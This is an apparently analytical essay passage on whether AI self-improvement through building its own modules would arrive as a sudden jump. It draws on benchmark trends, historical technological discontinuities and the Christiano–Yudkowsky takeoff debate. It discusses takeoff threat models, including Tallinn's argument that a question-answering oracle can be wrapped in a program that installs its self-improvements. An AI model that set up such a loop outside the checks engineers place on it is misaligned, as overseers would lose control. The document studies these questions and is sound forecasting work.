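This problem was central to a dispute about language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On several arithmetic tasks, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If building modules were an ability of this sort, premise 5 would look more plausible.

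In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring had produced most of the jumps. Many of the tests gave credit only if the whole answer was right. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. At 50 percent per symbol, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per symbol, it succeeds 11 percent of the time, at 90 percent, 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 90 percent of the time. Steady improvement on single symbols therefore looks like a long period of almost no progress followed by a sudden jump. When they rescored arithmetic answers by the number of wrong symbols, the curves became much smoother. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring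 rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

The choice of score explains many of the apparent jumps, but probably not all of them. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in training, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the prediction error fell below a certain value, and then improved. This happened even with scores that gave partial credit. The same year, Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues found that multiple-choice results are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong options as well as to the right one.

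The dispute bears on steps in capability, but its curves plot results against model size or training rather than time, so a sharp rise becomes a sudden event only if developers cross that range quickly. All-or-nothing scores can also be reasonable. A module with nine correct functions and one that crashes may be useless. If so, smooth progress on single functions would still produce a fairly abrupt change in how many modules work, which would be a step in effects whether or not the underlying ability counts as one.

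### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts studied how often technologies jump, to give people a starting point for guessing whether AI will. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, and a bounty on their website, then looked for data. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of explosives. They warn that choosing trends this way, rather than at random, heavily favours jumps, so their figures are something like an upper limit on how common jumps are.

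Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Altogether, 63 events produced such discontinuities, but most departed from trends too short or noisy to extrapolate confidently. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust, and these affected 12 of the 38 trends. On average, a trend had about one such discontinuity per thousand years, but together they accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in the trends.

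*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events and their likely causes. Two depended on new science. For about a thousand years, explosives had ranged from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which put them some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. In 1987, researchers found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. Theorists had thought no material could do so above about 30 kelvin.

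Other jumps happened because a technology had to reach a threshold on one measure before its progress on another counted. In 1919, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a discontinuity of 351 years. The Wright brothers' first aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, and if it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly far enough to cross until 1919, after sixteen years of improvement in speed. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957, because a missile that coasts most of the way cannot cross an ocean unless it is already travelling at thousands of miles an hour. Grace thinks that anyone watching rockets gain speed could have predicted the jump.

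The transatlantic flight is the closest of these cases to premise 5. A system might get better at building modules for years without affecting the record because it still needed an engineer for one step, then affect it suddenly once it no longer did. Whether the weaker versions would have so little effect is a separate question.

Some of the ten look more like odd decisions than advances. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air in 1918, when the previous record Grace knows of was about one mile, but its purpose was mainly to frighten Parisians. A jump in capability can therefore have small effects, and the survey also includes important advances that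 didn't cause a clear jump. Penicillin made syphilis much less unpleasant to treat but caused no discontinuity in deaths or cases. The printing press shows up more clearly as faster growth in the number of books than as a jump.

The *Great Eastern* also shows how much depends on the curve one extrapolates. If ships were growing linearly or exponentially, it came about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the naval ships' own discontinuities, which number eight or eleven depending on how one measures size, disappear. Ship size did not keep following the hyperbola, and about forty years passed after the *Great Eastern* before anyone built a bigger ship.

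Sudden changes in rate were more common than large, robust steps. Grace counts 15 trends with a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a step in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. The distinction between a step and a change in rate would then matter less in practice.

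The survey includes two trends from AI, and neither has a ten-year discontinuity. The Elo ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, except for a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Its effect on the field was far more abrupt, as it persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning.

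### The recent record for AI

The best-known measure of recent progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is likely to complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the tasks, fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and takes the point where the curve crosses 50 percent as the horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work alone.

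When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A revised set of tasks from METR (2026) gave a doubling time of about 197 days over the whole record and 131 days from 2023 onward, which is a change in the rate of growth. The size of the change depends partly on the tasks, since the earlier set gave a doubling time of 165 days from 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that progress will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. It expects that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts, will by then make up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power and so be unable to keep growing as fast.

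By late 2026 there was no sign of that slowdown. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is very fast exponential growth, about tenfold a year, but no step has been large enough to break the trend. A model six months ahead of the trend would have a horizon about three times as long as expected.

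However, equal multiples of human time may not be equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system whose underlying ability rose steadily would therefore appear to accelerate in that range. Outside it, Fithian found the logarithmic relation to be roughly right, so this effect cannot easily explain rapid doubling at much longer horizons. Ord's warning about measures that can go to infinity also applies to time horizons, because a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly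 reliable at the kinds of task METR uses but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

The research group Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the figures before 2023 are very uncertain. It also finds a similar but smaller change in METR's time horizons, an acceleration of 40 percent in October 2024. Both dates fall near the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained heavily with reinforcement learning and write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

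Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the change more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures and checking how well each curve predicts the later part. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, worked best for the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Taken literally, that is both a modest step in capability and a sudden change in rate, much like the pattern Grace noticed in older technologies.

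Fast continuous growth remains possible, because several curves that bend smoothly upward predicted almost as well. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained them for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

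There may have been a second acceleration since. The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the figure properly. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Because the threshold concerns the rate of growth, a company could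 cross it without any single model being a surprise.

If the pace of progress doubled twice in under three years, a chart would show two sharp bends, but with so few data points a smoothly accelerating curve would look much the same. A few more years of data would help distinguish the two, if the benchmarks remained useful that long. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also warns against reading too much into one strong result on agentic tasks, because it might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that developers cannot sustain.

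FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, looks the most like a jump. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI then declared the test saturated, and it now has almost no room to record another jump. The two scores alone cannot show whether the gain came in steps. A percentage score usually rises slowly at first, fast in the middle and slowly again near the top, even when the ability behind it grows steadily. Measured as odds, the best result rose from about 1:19 to about 41:1 in 14 months, which is nearly ten doublings, or an average of one every six weeks. FrontierMath is therefore good evidence of very fast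 growth in one field but weak evidence of a step.

Progress looks weaker on work that is harder to check. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether AI has leapt ahead thus depends on the choice of task as well as the scale, and a system that creates its own modules would need to do both the work that is easy to check and the work that isn't.

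Evidence of a step in effects is harder to find in these scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Todd finds that the revenue of leading AI companies seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Revenue is closer than a benchmark to what Christiano wanted to measure, but it would have to grow enormously before it visibly changed the doubling time of world output.

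## Whether module creation is a threshold or a matter of degree

Benchmark curves measure how fast AI systems are improving, but they don't show whether a system can have a partial ability to create modules. Premise 5 holds if either the ability arrives whole or partial forms of it exist but do little. A critic therefore has to show both that partial forms exist and that people benefit from them.

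### The jump to universality

The best general reason to expect an ability to appear all at once comes from the physicist David Deutsch. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) describes a "jump to universality", in which a gradually improving system undergoes one more small change and can then do everything in its domain. For example, the largest ordinary Roman numeral is M, for 1,000, so writing a million takes a thousand Ms. Each new symbol for a larger number would extend the range only a little. With place value, a digit's position shows whether it counts ones, tens, hundreds and so on, so ten symbols are enough to write any whole number, and a million takes seven digits.

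Computers made the same kind of jump. A machine that runs once through a list of 100 simple instructions, such as adding one to a counter, can never do more than 100 operations, and a longer list only raises that limit. If the machine also has an instruction that sends it back to an earlier step unless some counter has reached zero, then with enough memory it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. Deutsch points out that people rarely aimed at universality. They wanted to solve some narrower problem, and their solution turned out to be universal.

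The mathematician John von Neumann similarly thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could only build things simpler than themselves, while each machine above it could build something more complex than itself, and the process could become explosive. If creating modules works like this, the first half of premise 5 is true. A system might either be able to build every module or eventually run out of modules it can build, just as a number system either can or can't write every whole number.

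However, universality concerns what a system can do with unlimited time and memory. In that sense, software crossed the threshold decades ago. Any ordinary programming language can express every possible module, and a short program that lists all programs will eventually produce each one. A good module-creator differs from that universal but useless program in how long it takes, how often its modules work and how much help it needs, all of which are matters of degree.

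In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano replied to the universality argument that designers try to make each system as useful as they can. If universality is worth a lot, he argued, they will build it in early, even if that makes the system slower or more expensive, so the first universal systems will be poor ones. In 2018 he even suspected that researchers could already build a program that would keep learning without limit, and that nobody bothered because it would be far too slow. On this view the jump does happen, but at a level of performance where it changes very little. People who find the universality argument convincing, he thought, instead picture an early AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks year by year until it vanishes and the AI becomes universal.

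The reply is a stronger objection to a jump in what a system can do in principle than to a jump in what it can do without human help. Some systems might improve themselves a few times and then need a person to get them going again, while slightly better ones might never get stuck. Christiano considered this a version of the same argument, but it depends on how improvements lead to further improvements, which numerals don't illustrate.

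### Chimpanzees and humans

The main evidence for a threshold in intelligence itself is the human brain. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the comparison Yudkowsky relies on. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, producing a somewhat cleverer animal, then roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, with results that included language, mathematics and spaceships.

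*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sharpens the contrast by stressing how similar the two brains are. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no extra module for engineering. The main visible difference is size, and our ancestors' brains grew gradually. Smooth changes in the brain were therefore enough to produce an enormous gap in ability.

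The gap also opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about seven million years ago, while animal life diversified about 500 million years ago, in the Cambrian period. AI research is about 70 years old, so the same fraction of its history would be about one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* admits that the comparison is forced. But if it held, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year, and its economic effect before then would be too small to pass Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff.

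The example is awkward evidence for premise 5, because if humans have no module that chimpanzees lack, any threshold lay in the size or quality of existing parts rather than the arrival of a last module. The intermediate forms were also useful. *Homo erectus* probably had language but no mathematics, and still spread across most of the Old World.

Christiano conceded that the example is awkward for his own side too, but answered that evolution was not selecting for technological ability. A chimpanzee's success depends on finding food, avoiding predators and dealing with other chimpanzees, so there was little selection for being better at science or at passing on knowledge. A fairly simple change might have greatly improved these abilities and still not have occurred for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products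 but forgot to set up a sales department. When it hires salespeople, its sales leap from nearly nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit from the start would never have had such a leap left to make, and AI developers likewise care a great deal about usefulness.

Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are bad at technology because they are not general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and no animal evolved in conditions that rewarded all of them. Humans evolved to chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the brain that did this turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants too. He agreed with Christiano that, because developers are now aiming for generality, it should grow at least somewhat differently than it did in evolution. But he denied that anyone could infer from this that a nearly general system with a modest effect would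 come first.

The disagreement is then about whether AI developers would overlook a simple, powerful change, as evolution apparently did. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, but the critique moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* considers it obvious that simple changes were available, because otherwise humans could have evolved only through one fantastically lucky mutation that altered fifty things at once and needed all fifty. The commenter therefore asks why AI developers should be expected to miss such changes.

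Developers have missed some gains. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised one language model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 18 to 79 percent. The model could already solve most of the problems, but a company with every reason to want a better score had not noticed. This resembles, on a smaller scale, what happened with the chimpanzees. But researchers found the trick within about two years of the first models large enough to benefit from it, whereas evolution took millions of years. Because developers search on purpose, they probably miss fewer and smaller gains than evolution did, though they still miss some.

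The size of AI models gives another rough check. According to the notes to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. An unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the number of parameters therefore grew about a thousandfold in four years, which amounts to five quadruplings. Each model could do things the one before could not, but none pulled as far ahead of its predecessor as humans did of chimpanzees. Parameters are not equivalent to neurons, though, and a later quadrupling might still cross a threshold. According to the supplement, nobody knows where the thresholds are, and language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

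### Tallinn's dilemma

In a May 2011 email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky proposed that a takeoff could happen without any self-improvement. He argued that once engineers had worked out how to make a computer do arithmetic, computers surpassed people at it almost immediately, without having to rewrite their own code. If researchers came to understand prediction as well as they understand arithmetic, they might build an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, and it might surpass people just as suddenly. Tallinn thought about this for a day and replied that there were three possibilities.

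1. The oracle cannot foresee what changes to its own code and hardware would do. In that case it is not really more powerful than its creators, and nothing has taken off.
2. The oracle can foresee the effects better than its developers can, and it makes the changes. This is the familiar self-improving AI.
3. The oracle could find improvements to itself, but it leaves its code alone.

Tallinn first supposed that the third oracle would need something to restrain it. Karnofsky saw no reason for this, because a program that calculates a prediction and prints it does nothing else. Tallinn accepted the point but argued that the arrangement would be unstable, because anyone could turn the third case into the second by connecting the oracle to a trivial "master" program that queried it for better code and installed whatever it returned.

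This last step has held up well. A modern scaffold is a program of roughly that kind, and developers routinely wrap one around a model that by itself only produces text. Karnofsky later answered, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that an owner could run the improvement process for a fixed number of rounds, or until the system reached a set level of intelligence, and then stop with a better tool. That would let people control the process, but it would not slow the rounds down. He also observed that self-improving algorithms, though intuitively appealing, had not yet led to many explosions in software.

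The dilemma overlooks systems that fall between its first and second cases, because foresight comes in degrees. Suppose that one in ten of the changes engineers propose to an AI system helps, and that they can test ten changes a week. They will find about one improvement a week. If they instead test the top ten candidates from an oracle that is usually wrong about its own code, and two of those are good, progress doubles. A better oracle, with three good candidates in ten, triples it. Neither oracle can reliably foresee the effects of changing itself, so neither clearly belongs in the second case, but calling them no more powerful than their creators would ignore how much they speed up progress.

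Tallinn's wording allows for a gradual change, since it compares the oracle's foresight with that of its developers. He also expected developers to use early versions of an AI to build later ones in a long, iterative project, which is consistent with a gradual change. His argument shows that a sufficiently capable oracle would be hard to keep out of the loop. Whether the loop starts suddenly depends on how long the stage of intermediate oracles would last.

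### Weaker versions come first

Christiano's main argument in *Takeoff Speeds* is that the intermediate stages of AI self-improvement would last for years. A slightly worse version of most things is easier to build, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as good, somebody will build it first. An AI that is poor at improving AI but still worth using will therefore come first, followed by a mediocre one and then an excellent one. The poor one speeds up research slightly and the mediocre one speeds it up more, so progress is already fast by the time the excellent one arrives.

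Karnofsky had made a related point on the phone call before the emails. He expected that in any field, including understanding intelligence, a team of people and computers would surpass unaided people before a computer did so alone. This is nearly true by logic. A team can ignore its computer whenever the computer is wrong, as long as someone can tell, so the team surpasses unaided people as soon as the computer's help outweighs the trouble of using it. But a computer working alone has to be good at everything the job requires.

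Compilers and proof assistants, which Amodei and Steinhardt named in the conversation that MIRI published, are early members of this series. A defender of premise 5 could reply that they belong to a different series, because a compiler is a tool whose every function people chose, and better compilers would never lead to a system that notices what it lacks. That reply was reasonable in 2013, but it is much weaker now that coding agents write new modules on request, test them and sometimes work out what is missing. A comment in *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* describes self-improvement as a continuum, citing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some people argue that Claude Code is an early, partial case because it writes most of the code used to improve it. People are still involved in that process, and the comment raises the question of how much less involved they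 would have to be for the case to count fully.

In 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay as part of a debate with Christiano. He accepted its order of events but objected, in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that it implicitly used "before" to mean five years before, when it might mean five days. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time on an evolutionary timescale. By that standard, a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by a month, or even an hour.

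He also objected that in a feedback loop, smooth changes in the cause can produce abrupt changes in the effect. The usual illustration is a nuclear pile, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes the first one, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies away if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. Adding bricks raised *k* a little at a time. Fermi calculated that it would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, although the 57th was made of the same materials as the others. When the team ran the pile, *k* reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. At that rate, the number would have grown about 16,000-fold by the time the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

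The same pile also supports the gradual view. While *k* is below 1, one starting neutron leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, including the first. That makes 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so output climbs steeply well before the reaction can sustain itself. Each time Fermi's team pulled a control rod out a little further, their instruments showed the neutron level rise and then settle at a higher value. An AI laboratory on a similar path would see improvements lead to longer and longer runs of further improvements before it reached the point where a run could continue indefinitely. The laboratory would have time to notice if *k* crept upward over several years, but probably not if a single new model took it from 0.9 to 1.1.

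*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* doubts that the comparison to a nuclear pile fits, because a pile loses neutrons while a program keeps its improvements. Any AI that can consistently improve itself has therefore already passed the critical point in some sense, and the remaining question is how long each improvement takes. The essay also answers the claim that any AI able to do two-thirds of the work of AI research could do all of it, with the example that interns in many laboratories do much of the work but need a brilliant professor to solve a few of the problems.

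The argument from weaker predecessors therefore establishes that weaker systems come first, but only evidence can show how long before the stronger ones. OpenAI released Codex, a model for writing code, in 2021, and the essay's guess the following year was that it had made AI research a little easier. By late 2026, coding agents were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. It thus took at least five years to get from a slightly useful assistant to a strong one, which is strong evidence against the claim that partial forms of the ability do little. A sudden jump could still come later, but anyone who predicts one now has to explain why successive systems, each more helpful than the last so far, would stop becoming more helpful for a while and then produce a superintelligence.

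Christiano's argument depends on many people working on a problem. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and was far stronger than earlier programs. Christiano explained that too few people had cared about computer Go to develop the intermediate programs. He expected fewer such surprises once AI attracted hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Spending has since reached that scale, so the condition holds far better for coding agents than it did for Go. It may still fail for abilities that nobody can sell until they are complete.

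### The missing last piece

Yudkowsky and Soares have abilities of that kind in mind when they write about missing pieces. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* suggests that human intelligence may have needed many factors, each of which had to be good enough before the whole worked. AI might similarly have nearly everything it needs except, for example, long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and take off when a laboratory supplies the last piece. According to the supplement, there may be a dozen candidates for that piece.

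An agent that forgets everything at the end of each task can build a useful module today but will repeat the same mistakes tomorrow, so its skill at building modules never accumulates. If memory were the only thing missing, adding it could make a large difference at once. But before perfect memory exists, developers can have the agent write notes to a file and read them the next morning, or have an engineer remind it. These are poor substitutes, but each provides some of the benefit early, so the gain from perfect memory is smaller when it arrives.

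A small calculation shows why a threshold might appear and what makes it less sharp. Suppose a system has to build 20 new modules, all of which must work, and each works with the same probability, independently of the others. If each module is 90 percent reliable, all 20 work in only 12 percent of attempts. That figure rises to 36 percent at 95 percent reliability, 82 percent at 99 percent, and 98 percent at 99.9 percent. The all-or-nothing benchmark scores follow the same arithmetic.

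The system could test each module and make one fresh attempt at any that fails. If the test is perfect and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, a system that gets a module right 90 percent of the time on one attempt would end up with a working module 99 percent of the time. The last column below shows the number of modules that work at the first attempt.

| Reliability of each module | All 20 work first time | All 20 work after one repair | Average number working first time |
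|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 15% | 14 |
| 80% | 1% | 44% | 16 |
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 18 |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 19.8 |
| 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% | 19.98 |

Repair makes complete success possible at much lower reliability, and the success rate then rises more gradually as reliability improves. Raising reliability from 99 to 100 percent adds 18 points to the rate of complete success without repair, while no one-point increase adds more than about four with it. Further attempts help even more. With five tries at each module, a builder that is right only half the time completes all 20 in 53 percent of cases.

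The figures in the repair column depend on how many broken modules the test catches. If it catches only half, the builder that is 90 percent reliable finishes 32 percent of its systems instead of 82 percent. A second attempt may also repeat the first mistake, especially if the system misunderstood what the module was for. So the curve should keep more of its threshold shape where failures are harder to detect.

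Partial usefulness also flattens it. If each module is worth having separately, the value of the work follows the last column, which rises in a straight line with reliability. Even if the modules are worthless until all of them work, an engineer can fix the broken ones. Suppose checking a module takes a fifth as long as writing one, and fixing one takes as long as writing it. With a builder that is 70 percent reliable, the engineer spends as much time on checking and fixing as it would take to write 10 modules, four for checking and six for fixing. Writing all 20 would take twice as long. The same builder working alone would finish fewer than one system in a thousand. As reliability rises from 90 to 99 percent, the builder's chance of finishing a system alone rises from 12 to 82 percent, while the engineer's saving rises only from 70 to 79 percent.

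The same system would seem to cross a threshold if we measured only its unaided success, but to improve steadily if we measured the engineer's hours. Premise 5 is much more plausible for unaided success than for the engineer's hours. Even unaided success need not change overnight. If the error rate started at 10 percent and halved every six months, unaided success would rise from 12 percent to 36, 60, 78 and then 88 percent over two years, which is quick but gradual enough for people to see it coming.

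### Which threshold matters

By 2022, some of those who expected a jump had stopped tying it to self-improvement. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger answered critics who thought MIRI had paid the idea too much attention. They maintained that the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it left humans far behind, not that someone would build Yudkowsky's seed AI. They also said the past decade had persuaded them that people might fumble their way to an AI with dramatic abilities before it had done much to improve itself.

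Christiano replied in the comments that this missed a large part of the disagreement. He did not consider crossing *k* = 1 an important event. He thought AI-assisted research would pass that point well before takeoff, but that the resulting progress would at first be slow compared with that of human researchers and would speed up gradually. He also saw no reason to expect AI to be much better at AI research than at other work. Yudkowsky had once suggested it would be, because humans have a part of the brain for vision but none for code, and an AI could have a part for code. Christiano pointed out that the systems that had learned to program did so with much the same styles and tools as people.

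Soares conceded that he and Yudkowsky had perhaps conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds. He now thought the important step was crossing whichever came first, the self-improvement threshold or the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. He doubted that self-improvement would come first in the large, opaque models that developers were building, since these are harder to modify deliberately than a cleanly designed mind.

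Another participant argued for a threshold in generality, on the grounds that an AI that can do one science as well as human scientists probably has the machinery to do them all. A method that could produce a general-purpose astrophysicist but not a biochemist would be very surprising. Christiano expected AI to develop new neural network designs slightly faster than people do before it developed them radically faster. A commenter doubted this and gave research papers as an example. A model that cannot combine ideas from two distant fields produces a paper with no useful ideas, and the first model that can combine them is as likely to produce five useful ideas as half of one.

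Premise 5 is weaker after this exchange than it was in 2008. Soares still defended a general threshold, which an AI might cross through more training or a better architecture without building any modules for itself. Crossing it could produce a jump, and module creation might then be among the first things to benefit. But the argument would no longer start from the idea that making one's own parts is an all-or-nothing ability. Evidence from 2026 also weighs against a general threshold. Systems do far better on work that a computer can check than on designing evaluations or judging philosophical arguments, and the gap would not be so wide if the ability spread evenly across every field once it appeared.

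### Capability and usefulness

So far the gradual argument has assumed that people use weaker systems once they exist. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that someone can verify and on open-ended ones.

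The history of Deutsch's example fits their view. Place value made numerals universal in one step, and the Italian mathematician Fibonacci explained the system to European readers in 1202, but many merchants and officials kept their accounts in Roman numerals for centuries. They had staff who knew the old system, counting boards that worked well with it and no need to write very large numbers. A module-creating system could similarly arrive as a clear step in capability but spread through hospitals, banks and ministries only as fast as those institutions retrain people, rewrite rules and decide who is responsible when a module fails.

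Slow adoption can also work against the gradual view. Christiano's argument relies on weaker versions being in use, because their use funds the next version and shows people what is coming. If institutions didn't adopt the weaker versions, capability could build up unnoticed, and the first system good enough to overcome their reluctance would seem to appear suddenly. This would be a jump in effects, caused by the delay in adoption rather than by a threshold in the technology.

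The AI laboratory matters most for the argument about modules, and it adopts new tools unusually quickly. Its engineers build the systems, can try a new one on the day it first runs, and need no regulator's approval or customer's consent for a module that improves the laboratory's own software. The delays that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe could therefore hold back AI's effects on the rest of the economy for years but do little to slow the loop of self-improvement inside the laboratory. The remaining limits on that loop are the checks engineers choose to make before they let the system install each module, and the time and compute that their experiments take.

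## Whether capability comes from a few insights or from many parts

A laboratory can put a module-creating system to work on the day it first runs and still see no jump. The system's capability will jump only if the modules it lacks are few or easy to invent. A better design might supply ten missing modules within a week, but skill at design helps much less if the system lacks a hundred thousand and many of them depend on trials with real users or on facts that nobody has written down.

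Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their debate on this question. In one post, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the rest. "Lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, widens the gap. Information leaks narrow it, as do shared standards that help rivals use the leaked information. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list, but they disagreed about how lumpy the design of minds is.

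### UberTool and Engelbart

People already use some tools to improve others, and the chain can loop back to the first tool. When the loop is short and the help is strong, a whole set of tools may improve quickly together. Hanson thought that such bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history had lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy. His imaginary firm, UberTool, plans to find the right set of tools and keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

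Of the people Hanson knew, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people think, including people building better tools. His team did much of what he proposed. In 1968 it showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse seen in public, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but it had an enormous head start in an unusually general technology. The tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because the team would still have lacked the many small insights that a large community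 of builders and users supplies.

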